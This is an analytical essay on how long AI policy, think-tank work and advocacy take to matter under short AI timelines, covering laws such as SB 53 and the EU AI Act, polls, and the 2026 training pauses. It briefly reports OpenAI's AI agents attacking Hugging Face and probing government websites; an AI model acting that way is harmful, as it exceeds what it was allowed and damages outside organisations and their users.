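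Mentors can lose less research time by taking fellows onto projects they would have run anyway. Forethought points out that direct work to prepare for AI arriving early also builds a research community, which can move on to other problems if AI arrives late. A senior researcher who needs help with experiments this spring can get it from two fellows and leave them better prepared for the next project. Designing a course from scratch would probably take the same researcher several months, and the fellows would learn less about how to handle failed experiments.

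## Think-tank and policy work

The lead time of policy work depends mostly on the officials and legislators who have to adopt it. It ranges from a few days, for a briefing that changes an official's mind, to more than seven years for parts of the European Union's AI Act.

### How a report becomes a rule

Officials always have more problems than they have time to address, so an idea first has to get onto their agenda. Somebody then writes a draft that specifies whom the rule covers, what they have to do and what happens if they don't. A vote turns the draft into law. A regulator then usually publishes guidance on what the law means in practice, and serious enforcement begins only once companies know what to comply with.

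California's SB 53 moved quickly through the early stages of policymaking. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the safety of the largest AI models and asked a group of academics for advice. They published their report in June 2025. The next month Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, rewrote SB 53 to draw on the report, and Newsom signed it in September. Companies had to comply from January 2026, about six months after the report came out. Few reports have the advantages this one had, because the governor had requested it and an experienced sponsor already had a bill in progress.

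Guidance on how to apply a law can matter almost as much as the vote to pass it, and an analyst who improves a paragraph of that guidance can change whom the law covers without another vote. For example, the EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, including recruitment. An employer might hope to avoid them by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), that won't necessarily work under the European Commission's draft guidance, where the system's actual influence on the decision matters.

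Enforcement requires institutions as well as rules. Germany had to pass a law to make its Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, with a separate authority for banks and insurers. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

### How long recent AI laws took

The last column below applies the on-time formula for the hypothetical forecaster from earlier. It gives the chance, rounded to the nearest 5%, that a proposal introduced in January 2027 would take effect before transformative AI arrives if it moved at the same pace.

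| Measure | Proposed | Applies from | Months | What it requires | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | 12 | Developers of the largest models publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | 90% |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Jan 2027 | 22 | Similar safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | 75% |
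| EU AI Act: banned uses | Apr 2021 | Feb 2025 | 45 | Nobody may use AI for social scoring or, with some exceptions, to recognise emotions at work | 50% |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Aug 2025 | 51 | Providers document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data | 50% |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Apr 2021 | Dec 2027 | 79 | Requirements for AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing | 40% |
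| EU AI Act: regulated products | Apr 2021 | Aug 2028 | 87 | The same for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 35% |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Jun 2026 | Not yet law | 6 so far | Still changing; covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | – |
| White House accord | – | Signed Sep 2026 | – | Nothing legally; six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | – |

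The two state laws are the only ones that took less than two years. They cover few companies and mainly require documents and reports, which makes them easier to pass than a code for every industry. Looking only at enacted laws also leaves out the many bills that didn't pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law.

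The on-time formula therefore needs another factor for legislation, the chance *q* that anyone adopts the proposal at all:

expected value = *V* × *q* × *S(d)*

For the forecaster, slowing a state law from California's pace to New York's reduces *S(d)* from 90% to 75%, a loss of one-sixth. Raising the law's chance of passing from one in nine to two in nine doubles its value. Within that range, waiting ten months for a better sponsor or a friendlier legislature is worthwhile. The same wait is much harder to justify for someone who expects automated AI research during 2027.

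A law that passes may never apply as written. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for most uses, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, and delayed the rules for regulated products by a year. The official reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities they needed. The new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when the standards are ready. But a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so some systems sold during the delay may escape the rules for years.

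The Commission proposed the Omnibus, which postpones the Act's high-risk rules, in November 2025. It entered into force eight months later, about a tenth of the time the EU will have taken to apply those rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for only delaying the rules instead of fixing the Act, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems.

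Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the original law's main duties had taken effect. The new law relies on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

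At the other extreme, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and the companies could start on their promises the same day. But no court can make them keep those promises, so the accord's value depends on whether they would have done the same things anyway and whether they keep the promises when doing so becomes expensive.

### Campos's case for working with companies

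In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Siméon Campos, writing with Amber Dawn Ace, gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. He thought that advocates would have to change public opinion before politicians acted, and that a big enough shift in the United States would probably take more than seven years. He also set a high bar for a "strong" effect, giving the example of a law that forces companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training.

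Campos was more hopeful about persuading the companies. Fewer than 15 were then in a position to build AGI first, and some of the leading ones had staff who took the risks seriously. If AGI took longer, more companies and some governments would join the race, and each company's conduct would matter less. He gave a 75% probability that work with companies was more promising before 2030 than after.

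That 75% compares the same work at two dates, not company work with national policy work, though Campos said in the comments that he preferred company work because it seemed easier and fewer people did it. Misha Yagudin, a commenter, pointed out that a probability like this doesn't show how much more the work would achieve, which is what a planner most needs to know.

Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, replied that governments would be "a central player" if anyone got close to advanced AI. He compared AI to cyber weapons, whose development people in the 1990s and 2000s expected the private sector to lead. Companies did do much of the development, but states funded, regulated and directed it. He also noted that the draft AI Act already contained requirements for general-purpose AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

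Campos answered that governments can be ambitious on subjects nobody is watching, but do as little as they can get away with on subjects many people care about, and he expected AI to be one of those. The EU might be an exception, because it is further removed from voters, but he doubted its rules would do much about the worst risks from American and British companies.

Four years later, Belfield's prediction that governments would get involved has come true. The AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including some American companies, to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But nothing in the table meets Campos's standard for a strong measure, and the laws that came quickly mostly require companies to write down what they do and keep to it, so his 70% still looks reasonable for strong measures.

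His argument that public opinion would move too slowly has held up less well. California had a law in force three years after he wrote. In November 2026, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But people who dislike a data centre near their home don't necessarily want strict rules on training AI, so this may help bills on data centres far more than bills on AI training.

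Working with companies is faster than passing a law. METR's study of Anthropic needed only the company's consent. But a company can withdraw access when it becomes inconvenient, and its rivals can refuse to offer it.

Law and company work can also build on each other. Leading developers had already published their own safety frameworks when Wiener rewrote SB 53, and this made it easier to require one from every large developer. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law prevents quiet violations better than it prevents weak promises. Someone advising a company today may be writing part of a later law, so it helps to put the advice in terms a regulator could check.

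### Policy windows

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments ignore a proposal for years and then adopt it within months. In his account, a *policy window* opens when a problem has attracted attention, a workable solution is available, and the politics favour action. A disaster or an election can open one. It closes when attention shifts to other issues or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done so badly.

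Nobody can schedule a crisis, but analysts can have a proposal ready for one. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in exactly three years, that windows open at random about once every two years, and that a law takes effect a year after its window opens. The chance of catching at least one window is then

1 − *e*^(−0.5 × *t*)

where *t* is the number of years in which a window would still be useful. A draft that is ready today can use any window in the next two years, which gives it a 63% chance. A draft that takes a year to write has a 39% chance, and a report that takes two years has none. These numbers are invented, but they show why a proposal can be too late well before the technology arrives.

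A policy window can open without a crisis, because new ideas can be added to a bill that is already moving. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 with no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, which ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made much more urgent. People with ideas about such models could work through the existing bill instead of spending years getting a separate one onto the agenda.

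American policy may have a window of this kind in early 2027. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. One possible starting point is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their first version in June. The act would have used preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

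On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep laws that protect people better. Three days later, governors from both parties asked that the federal government handle national and international risks and that states regulate how people use AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to any three-year freeze on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads the technology industry's trade group, replied that conflicting state laws and definitions are hard on small companies.

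The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can change the text then. One open question is who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A lawyer could compare three possible answers and draft a clause for each within a few weeks. A better study would be of little use if it came out after the vote.

Congress may still pass nothing during this window. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number usually needed to end debate on a bill, and neither chamber's majority is large enough to override a veto. The administration has also been trying to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat some of them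 as invalid. But Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Someone with a draft bill ready could offer it to several states at once, so a single veto would matter less.

### How soon legislators need evidence

Paul Kellner's *Do research findings need to be timely to influence policy making?*, the best review of this question, finds that research has to be timely to influence policy but that being timely isn't enough. One study it covers drew on interviews and a workshop with UK Parliament staff, who said that researchers who want to influence an inquiry or debate have to be ready within days or weeks. That leaves time to summarise existing work, interview a few experts or analyse an existing dataset, but not to run a new trial.

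Kellner also describes interviews with 18 American policymakers about the opioid crisis. One said the evidence needed to be "directionally correct", not accurate to three decimal places. Wells and Blomkamp's *Shorter timeframes, co-designed, with “first-cut” insights* reports similar views from Australian workshops, where officials wanted some results in weeks or months and were happy with early findings if these were credible and pointed clearly in one direction.

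Greater certainty may not make up for evidence arriving late. Kellner summarises a computer simulation in which groups of imaginary policymakers changed their opinions in response to new evidence and to one another. Evidence had to be reasonably certain to have any effect, but no amount of extra certainty helped if it came too late. The researchers had expected certainty and timeliness to partly compensate for each other. The model covered only intelligence analysts and food inspectors, and it gave everyone in a group equal power, whereas power in a legislature is unequal.

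Most of the other evidence records what officials say they need, and people who are short of time will naturally ask for something quick and simple. A review of 21 studies of legislatures found that eight listed lack of time and pressure for quick decisions as an obstacle to using research, while only two listed late research. Six reported that it helps to have research available when a window opens. Speed therefore matters, but a brief that arrives on time can still fail because officials don't have time to read it. In an Australian survey of more than 2,000 officials, over half said they didn't have enough time to read the academic literature on their subject.

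### What think tanks can produce

Preparation times vary widely, and the ones below are rough guesses for a small, experienced team.

| Product | Time to prepare | Who uses it | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Days to weeks | Staff preparing a hearing or a vote | The team doesn't know the subject well enough |
| Draft legal text | Weeks to months | A legislator with a bill | Nobody sponsors it |
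| Advice to a company | Weeks to months | Safety and policy staff | Executives overrule them |
| Secondment to government | Months to arrange | A ministry or regulator | The job turns out to have little influence |
| Long report | One to two years | Other analysts and senior officials | The decision comes first |
| Technical standard | Three years or more | Companies that have to show compliance | The members can't agree |

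In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that the field writes too many reports and doesn't draft enough legislation. By quick estimates, work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. Another estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, is that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. Dickens thinks it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years building a consensus through reports, but that the consensus would probably come too late. Two of his four main recommendations are to draft legislation and to talk to policymakers.

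He wrote the review in three months and has no background in policy, so he may have missed work that people do quietly, such as briefing officials. But his recommendation fits the timing evidence. An official who likes a draft clause can use it that week, but with a report they still have to find somebody to write the clause. Forethought similarly favours detailed plans that rely on existing techniques if AI arrives soon, and considers junior political office better suited to a world where it arrives later.

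Long reports can still be worth writing when people disagree about what to aim for. One example is *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which RAND, an American research institute, published in March. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for humans and AI to live together that leaves people with real control over their lives. The second is an international security arrangement that keeps relations between rivals stable enough for anyone to build the first. They hope to turn a polarised debate into work on specific strategies.

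Officials cannot enact that argument as it stands. If it persuades people on both sides of the debate about racing with China that they need the same security arrangement, it could improve many later proposals, much like the course setting that Ord recommends. But those proposals would still take time to draft and negotiate, and an international arrangement would take longer than most. With perhaps five years left, a report like this should probably lead to a first draft of a proposal within months.

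Quick briefings also depend on longer research. A team can explain in three days what an incident means for a bill only if it already knows the bill and the technology, and it often knows them because someone spent a year on a report. It also makes sense to keep some staff free for unplanned questions, because if every analyst is committed to a report for the next 18 months, none of them can help a committee that votes in a few days.

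Secondments, in which an organisation lends an expert to a government, also shorten the lead time, because the expert can correct a draft before outsiders know it exists. Officials at the Australian workshops told Wells and Blomkamp that they could help researchers anticipate policy changes, and someone inside a ministry hears about those changes first. The secondment has to begin before the crisis, though, since security checks and contracts can take months.

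Work on technical standards may be worthwhile even on short timelines, although standards are slow to produce. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the ones that the AI Act needed, and work on them was still unfinished in November 2026. Their lateness was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months. An expert might have achieved more by removing even part of that delay than by writing another report on why the rules matter. Now that the dates are fixed, faster standards can't bring the rules forward, but they can still help companies comply and make it harder for them to claim that they didn't know how.

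### Reports that nobody can act on

Even well-timed policy work is of little use if nobody knows what to recommend. Dickens (2025) raises this objection in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, which concerns problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers intended. His list includes misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems, a gradual loss of human influence and serious moral mistakes. He compares them to philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and doubts that another ten will be enough. He argues that all of them need to be solved, since failing at any one could be catastrophic, and thinks separate research agendas are very unlikely to do this in time.

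Dickens would work to raise the chance that somebody eventually solves these problems. He considers looking for better approaches, pausing AI development, using human-level AI to help before anyone builds superintelligence, and steering superintelligence towards solving them. He prefers a pause but doubts it is achievable. The third option resembles punting. A commenter, calebp, thought Dickens underrated it, because human-level AI should be able to make progress on any problem that humans could.

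The number of problems is a weaker argument against research than it seems. Suppose there are five, that humanity has a 60% chance of solving each independently, and that failing at any one ruins the future. The chance of solving all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Research that raises one of the chances from 60% to 70% increases the total to about 9%. That is a gain of only about one percentage point, but the total rises by one-sixth, just as it would if there were only one problem. A pause that helped with all five could easily increase the total more, but nobody knows how to get one.

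That last condition matters to people choosing a job. One commenter, who studies how AI might concentrate wealth and power, wanted a global pause and had no idea how to contribute to one, but could see ways to make progress on their own subject. They added that research is more likely to make a difference if its author has thought about who should read it and whether those readers have the power to act on its recommendations.

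This seems a better test than whether research can solve the whole problem. A government doesn't need a theory of consciousness to stop companies from deleting records that might one day show whether an AI system could suffer. It can plan how to pay benefits to ten times as many claimants before it knows how people will find meaning without work. Both proposals have an obvious recipient and could be ready within a year. A report that ends by calling for a global conversation about values has neither advantage, and Dickens's objection applies fully to it.

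### Whether short timelines are the industry's story

Some critics think that policymakers who plan for AGI are helping AI companies. *AGI Hype* argues that if AGI doesn't arrive, rules for ordinary AI would limit the companies' power, while rules written for AGI would leave them free to profit from everything else. If AGI does arrive, it is unclear how either kind of rule would affect them. A company that cares only about profit should therefore want governments to worry about AGI rather than copyright, transparency and market power.

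The charity AlgorithmWatch makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that long-term risks are real but objects to AGI taking up so much attention when today's models already need rules. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* warns that politicians are adopting the companies' promises as their own goals. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. However, the question was about a method rather than when AGI would arrive, and the survey dates from early 2025, before most of the progress behind the recent forecasts.

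A commenter on *AGI Hype* asked what someone should do who believes AGI is close and therefore wants companies to stop building it. The commenter argued that the prediction isn't false just because dishonest people also make it to attract investors. The author agreed that the risk could be real and objected only to basing policy on the industry's claims about it. The author said officials should weigh research from across the field, then divide their effort between near and distant risks.

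Short timelines have better support from organizations that don't sell AI models, such as METR and the AI Futures Project, than they did in early 2025. These two organizations still aren't fully independent of the AI companies. Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, so an official has good reason to want a public body to have access similar to METR's before relying on METR's findings.

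European policy partly fits the critics' account. The EU postponed its rules for AI used in everyday decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, but kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. However, the official reason for the delay was that standards were late, and the general-purpose rules include duties on copyright and training data, which the critics also want. The AI Act is evidence that one law can cover both kinds of risk, even if attention to one reduces attention to the other.

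The greater danger may be that a government believes in an early date too firmly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that if AGI is ten years away instead of one or two, desperate measures to win a race are unnecessary. A government could avoid betting on a date by making some of its rules conditional. Dickens suggests requiring companies to stop training larger models when a specified warning sign appears, until they have put agreed safeguards in place. Legislators could pass such a rule in 2027 without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, but they would have to agree on what counts as a warning sign and who checks for it. A think tank could start drafting those provisions now.

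## Public advocacy and efforts to buy time

Campos doubted that campaigns aimed at voters could work in time, because he expected American opinion to take more than seven years to shift enough. He also thought publicity could do harm, because it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, and a government that understood its power might decide to build it. He gave a 60% chance that avoiding publicity about AGI risk was better advice if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later, when governments would know about its power anyway.

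In the comments on his essay, Campos explained that a government could easily join in developing AGI. The largest training runs in 2022 probably cost no more than $200 million, and even France could have spent $50 billion and made AGI arrive considerably sooner. Warnings might not deter a government either. If it feared misuse, it would want to build AGI before its rivals, and if it feared accidents, it might trust itself to be more careful than they were.

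A novelist who was about to publish a story about uncontrollable AI disagreed. The novelist thought governments would get involved as AI progressed, whatever anyone said about the dangers. Public concern could also slow development by changing how AI researchers saw their work, since building stronger AI looks heroic only while most people think it is a good thing. Campos agreed that status matters, but he thought researchers in San Francisco cared much more about their colleagues' opinions than the public's, so he would have tried to persuade scientists instead. The novelist doubted that anyone could reach scientists without also reaching the public, since journalists read scientific papers too.

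The novelist was right about governments. ChatGPT and its successors have probably done far more than any safety campaign to make AI's power known. Campos had allowed for this by limiting his advice to the period when governments knew little about AGI. The reaction he feared has happened anyway. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he worries that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), though he hardly needed safety campaigners to learn that AI was powerful.

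### How fast opinion moved

American opinion shifted much faster than Campos expected. Each year, the Pew Research Center asks adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The party figures include people who lean towards each party.

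| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Almost the entire rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out, so campaigners had little time to cause it. A reporter who had argued early in 2023 for slowing AI down recalled in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that the idea was then practically taboo in the technology industry. Five months later, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that in a second poll that September, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

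National concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. If this continues, AI could become a partisan issue, which would make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both parties. Adults under 30 used to be less worried than older people, but 55% of them are now more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

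Several polls have asked directly about the speed of development. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Few people object to being careful, so the result probably overstates support for a slowdown. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The drop from 72% in 2023 to 64% doesn't show that opinion has softened, because the pollsters asked different questions.

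A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, but most also thought that the United States has to develop it faster than China. Politicians can therefore cite the poll to support either slowing AI down or racing China.

Most voters have wanted slower AI development since 2023, but Congress still hasn't passed a law to slow it. Voters disagree about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll they split almost evenly between the technology industry, the states and Congress, and in the October survey about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI. Many are thinking about jobs rather than AI takeover. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and in the October survey people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

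This makes advocacy look better on short timelines than it did in 2022. Many people already think AI is moving too fast, so campaigners no longer have to spend seven years persuading them of that. They can use the months before a vote to persuade these people to ask for a particular measure.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed almost immediately, and Elon Musk also expressed support. Later that month, OpenAI paused training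 of its latest models after agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

Anthropic then slowed down as well. On 30 November it announced that it would not start pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model gets its basic abilities from a huge dataset. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

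The incidents are by far the simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses. A company whose agents are breaking into other organisations' computers has good reasons to stop, whether or not anyone is campaigning. Outside pressure may have affected how long OpenAI paused and how much it told the public, but there is little evidence either way.

Public opinion can't have been a new cause, because it hadn't recently changed. Pew measured concern in late June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the figure was almost the same as in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey in which majorities already thought AI was advancing too quickly. The incidents may have made people care more about what they already believed. The companies also influenced the public. Hornstein notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that their September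 pledges made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington aware of AI's risks.

Campaigning more plausibly contributed to Anthropic's delay. Amodei ruled out an incident at his own company, although OpenAI's troubles had made a slowdown easier to defend. He could also use arguments that campaigners had been making for years. Employees were applying pressure from inside, and one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned after accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The influence seems to have come more through colleagues' opinions, the route Campos recommended, than through voters forcing the company to act.

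Campaigns and incidents have not changed President Trump's position. By October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, and he still opposed a slowdown.

### What a year's delay is worth

*Buying time* means delaying the arrival of transformative AI or slowing its last stages. It raises the on-time probability of every project that the deadline threatens, which makes it unusual among the things advocates can ask for. If transformative AI arrives a year later than it otherwise would, a project with a lead time of *d* years has the chance of finishing in time that a project one year shorter used to have:

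gain from a one-year delay = *S(d* − 1) − *S(d)*

This is simply the chance that AI would have arrived during the project's last year. For the hypothetical forecaster, with projects that start in January 2027, the gains are:

| Lead time | On time without a delay | On time with a one-year delay | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 2 years | 72% | 90% | 18 |
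| 3 years | 60% | 72% | 12 |
| 4 years | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 5 years | 46% | 50% | 4 |
| 9 years | 30% | 34% | 4 |

Two-year projects gain most because she thinks AI is most likely to arrive in 2028. A five-year project gains little because it would usually still finish too late.

Suppose a field has 100 equally valuable projects, 20 for each lead time from one to five years. On average, about 64 finish in time without a delay, and about 74 finish with a one-year delay. The delay therefore adds almost 11 finished projects, while starting one extra project adds only about 0.64. If a campaign for a delay costs as much as one project, it is a better use of the money if its chance of success is above 6%. In a field ten times as large, the threshold is 0.6%, because a delay helps every project.

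However, if a campaign takes two years and AI hasn't arrived by then, the delay comes too late to affect the one-year and two-year projects. The gain falls to about five finished projects, and the required chance of success doubles to 12%.

In his reply to Ord, Dickens argued that people already do too much work on alignment and too little on lengthening timelines, because alignment research is less likely to succeed the less time it has. He added that the choice between them also depends on how achievable each is. The calculation supports him if a campaign has even a modest chance of gaining a year for everyone. But nobody has good evidence of how likely that is, and the delays companies have agreed to so far are much shorter than a year.

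If Anthropic's six weeks delayed AI's arrival by the full six weeks, a project due at the end of 2028 would gain about two percentage points, which is the maximum. If Anthropic was going to reach AI first and its closest rival was two weeks behind, AI would arrive only two weeks later and the project would gain 0.7 points. If a rival was already ahead, the project would gain nothing.

Amodei also wants to slow the last stages, when AI does much of the work of building its successors. According to UA.News, he proposes a waiting period, at first about 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. If it took five such models to go from automated AI research to superintelligence, the waits would add 10 to 15 months. The real delay would be shorter because developers could keep working with their older models, but it would come when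 safety researchers had the strongest systems to study.

### Objections to buying time

If a careful company waits, its rivals can catch up, and waiting can do more harm than good if a more reckless rival ends up making the decisions that matter. For this reason, OpenAI's researchers want the whole industry to agree on common safety rules. But competitors who agree to slow down together might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that applied to every American developer would solve both problems. It would not bind China, so an American delay could last only as long as the American lead unless other countries joined.

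The time could also be wasted, as it would be if computing power built up during a moratorium, which Ord fears. Amodei admits that smaller experiments are continuing at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time. If they make up half, the six-week delay is effectively three weeks. But he has moved staff to safety work, and he says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. This condition is more useful than a fixed date because a team that hasn't finished its safeguards doesn't have to resume training.

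The third difficulty is enforcement. Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to pause existed when OpenAI first slowed down. There was only a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before release and a proposal from Demis Hassabis for an industry standards body. Amodei now says that only a law can make everyone comply. He wants independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and a regulator that can ban a dangerous model. But he leaves the regulator to decide how capable a model has to be before the rules apply.

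OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI's intelligence can exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring intelligence by *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its own models have improved and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A limit that each company measures in its own way is very hard to enforce, and OpenAI doesn't say what should happen to a company that breaks it.

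Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Anthropic could gain from rules that burden its competitors, and slower progress would save any leading company some of the rising cost of new models. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though a broker also began recommending them that day. Economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation quietly over many years, and that they lose influence when the public is paying attention. A delay helps other people's projects just as much even if the company that agrees to it profits. The motive matters more for the details of the rules, such as whether small developers have to follow requirements designed for Anthropic.

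Campos thought it 80% likely that relying on large-scale coordination called for more caution if AGI came before 2030, because coordination takes so long. He wrote that anyone who did so should start building the coalition within the next few years. Four years have passed since then, so advocates who expect AGI in 2028 have to work with the coalition they already have. It now includes the heads of two leading AI companies and, judging by polls, most of the public.

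### When a predicted year passes quietly

Short timelines give a campaign urgency, but they can also discredit it. Ord warns that most people hear a named year as a deadline and feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by then. He expects such complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* and the media often reported it as a precise prediction. If the people who warned about AI lose their reputation that way and AI arrives late, they will have less influence when they would have had more time to use it.

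The 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if 2028 feels basically like the present, people warning of doom should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on it. Its author suspects that frightening forecasts spread partly because they match people's distress, which would make things always seem to be getting worse, whether or not they were.

Oliver Habryka objected that 2028 was the wrong year for such a test. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would barely count against their views. Others replied that the public hears mainly about the earliest dates, because surprising predictions get more attention. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased this way and said he would like to help produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines.

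The essay also asked whether the *AI 2027* team had believed their date or had picked one close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short, though by the time he replied he had moved his median back about a year, to the end of 2028. One of his co-authors later explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. That explanation is honest, but readers who saw only the title could not have known it.

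The test in the essay now looks easy to pass, since 2026 already feels very different from 2025. AI agents have attacked real organisations, and leading developers have delayed training. Individual forecasts can still turn out wrong, though. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concluded soon afterwards that this had not happened. It also called the share of code a poor measure, because Anthropic employees reported speed-ups of only 20–40% while AI was writing much of their code.

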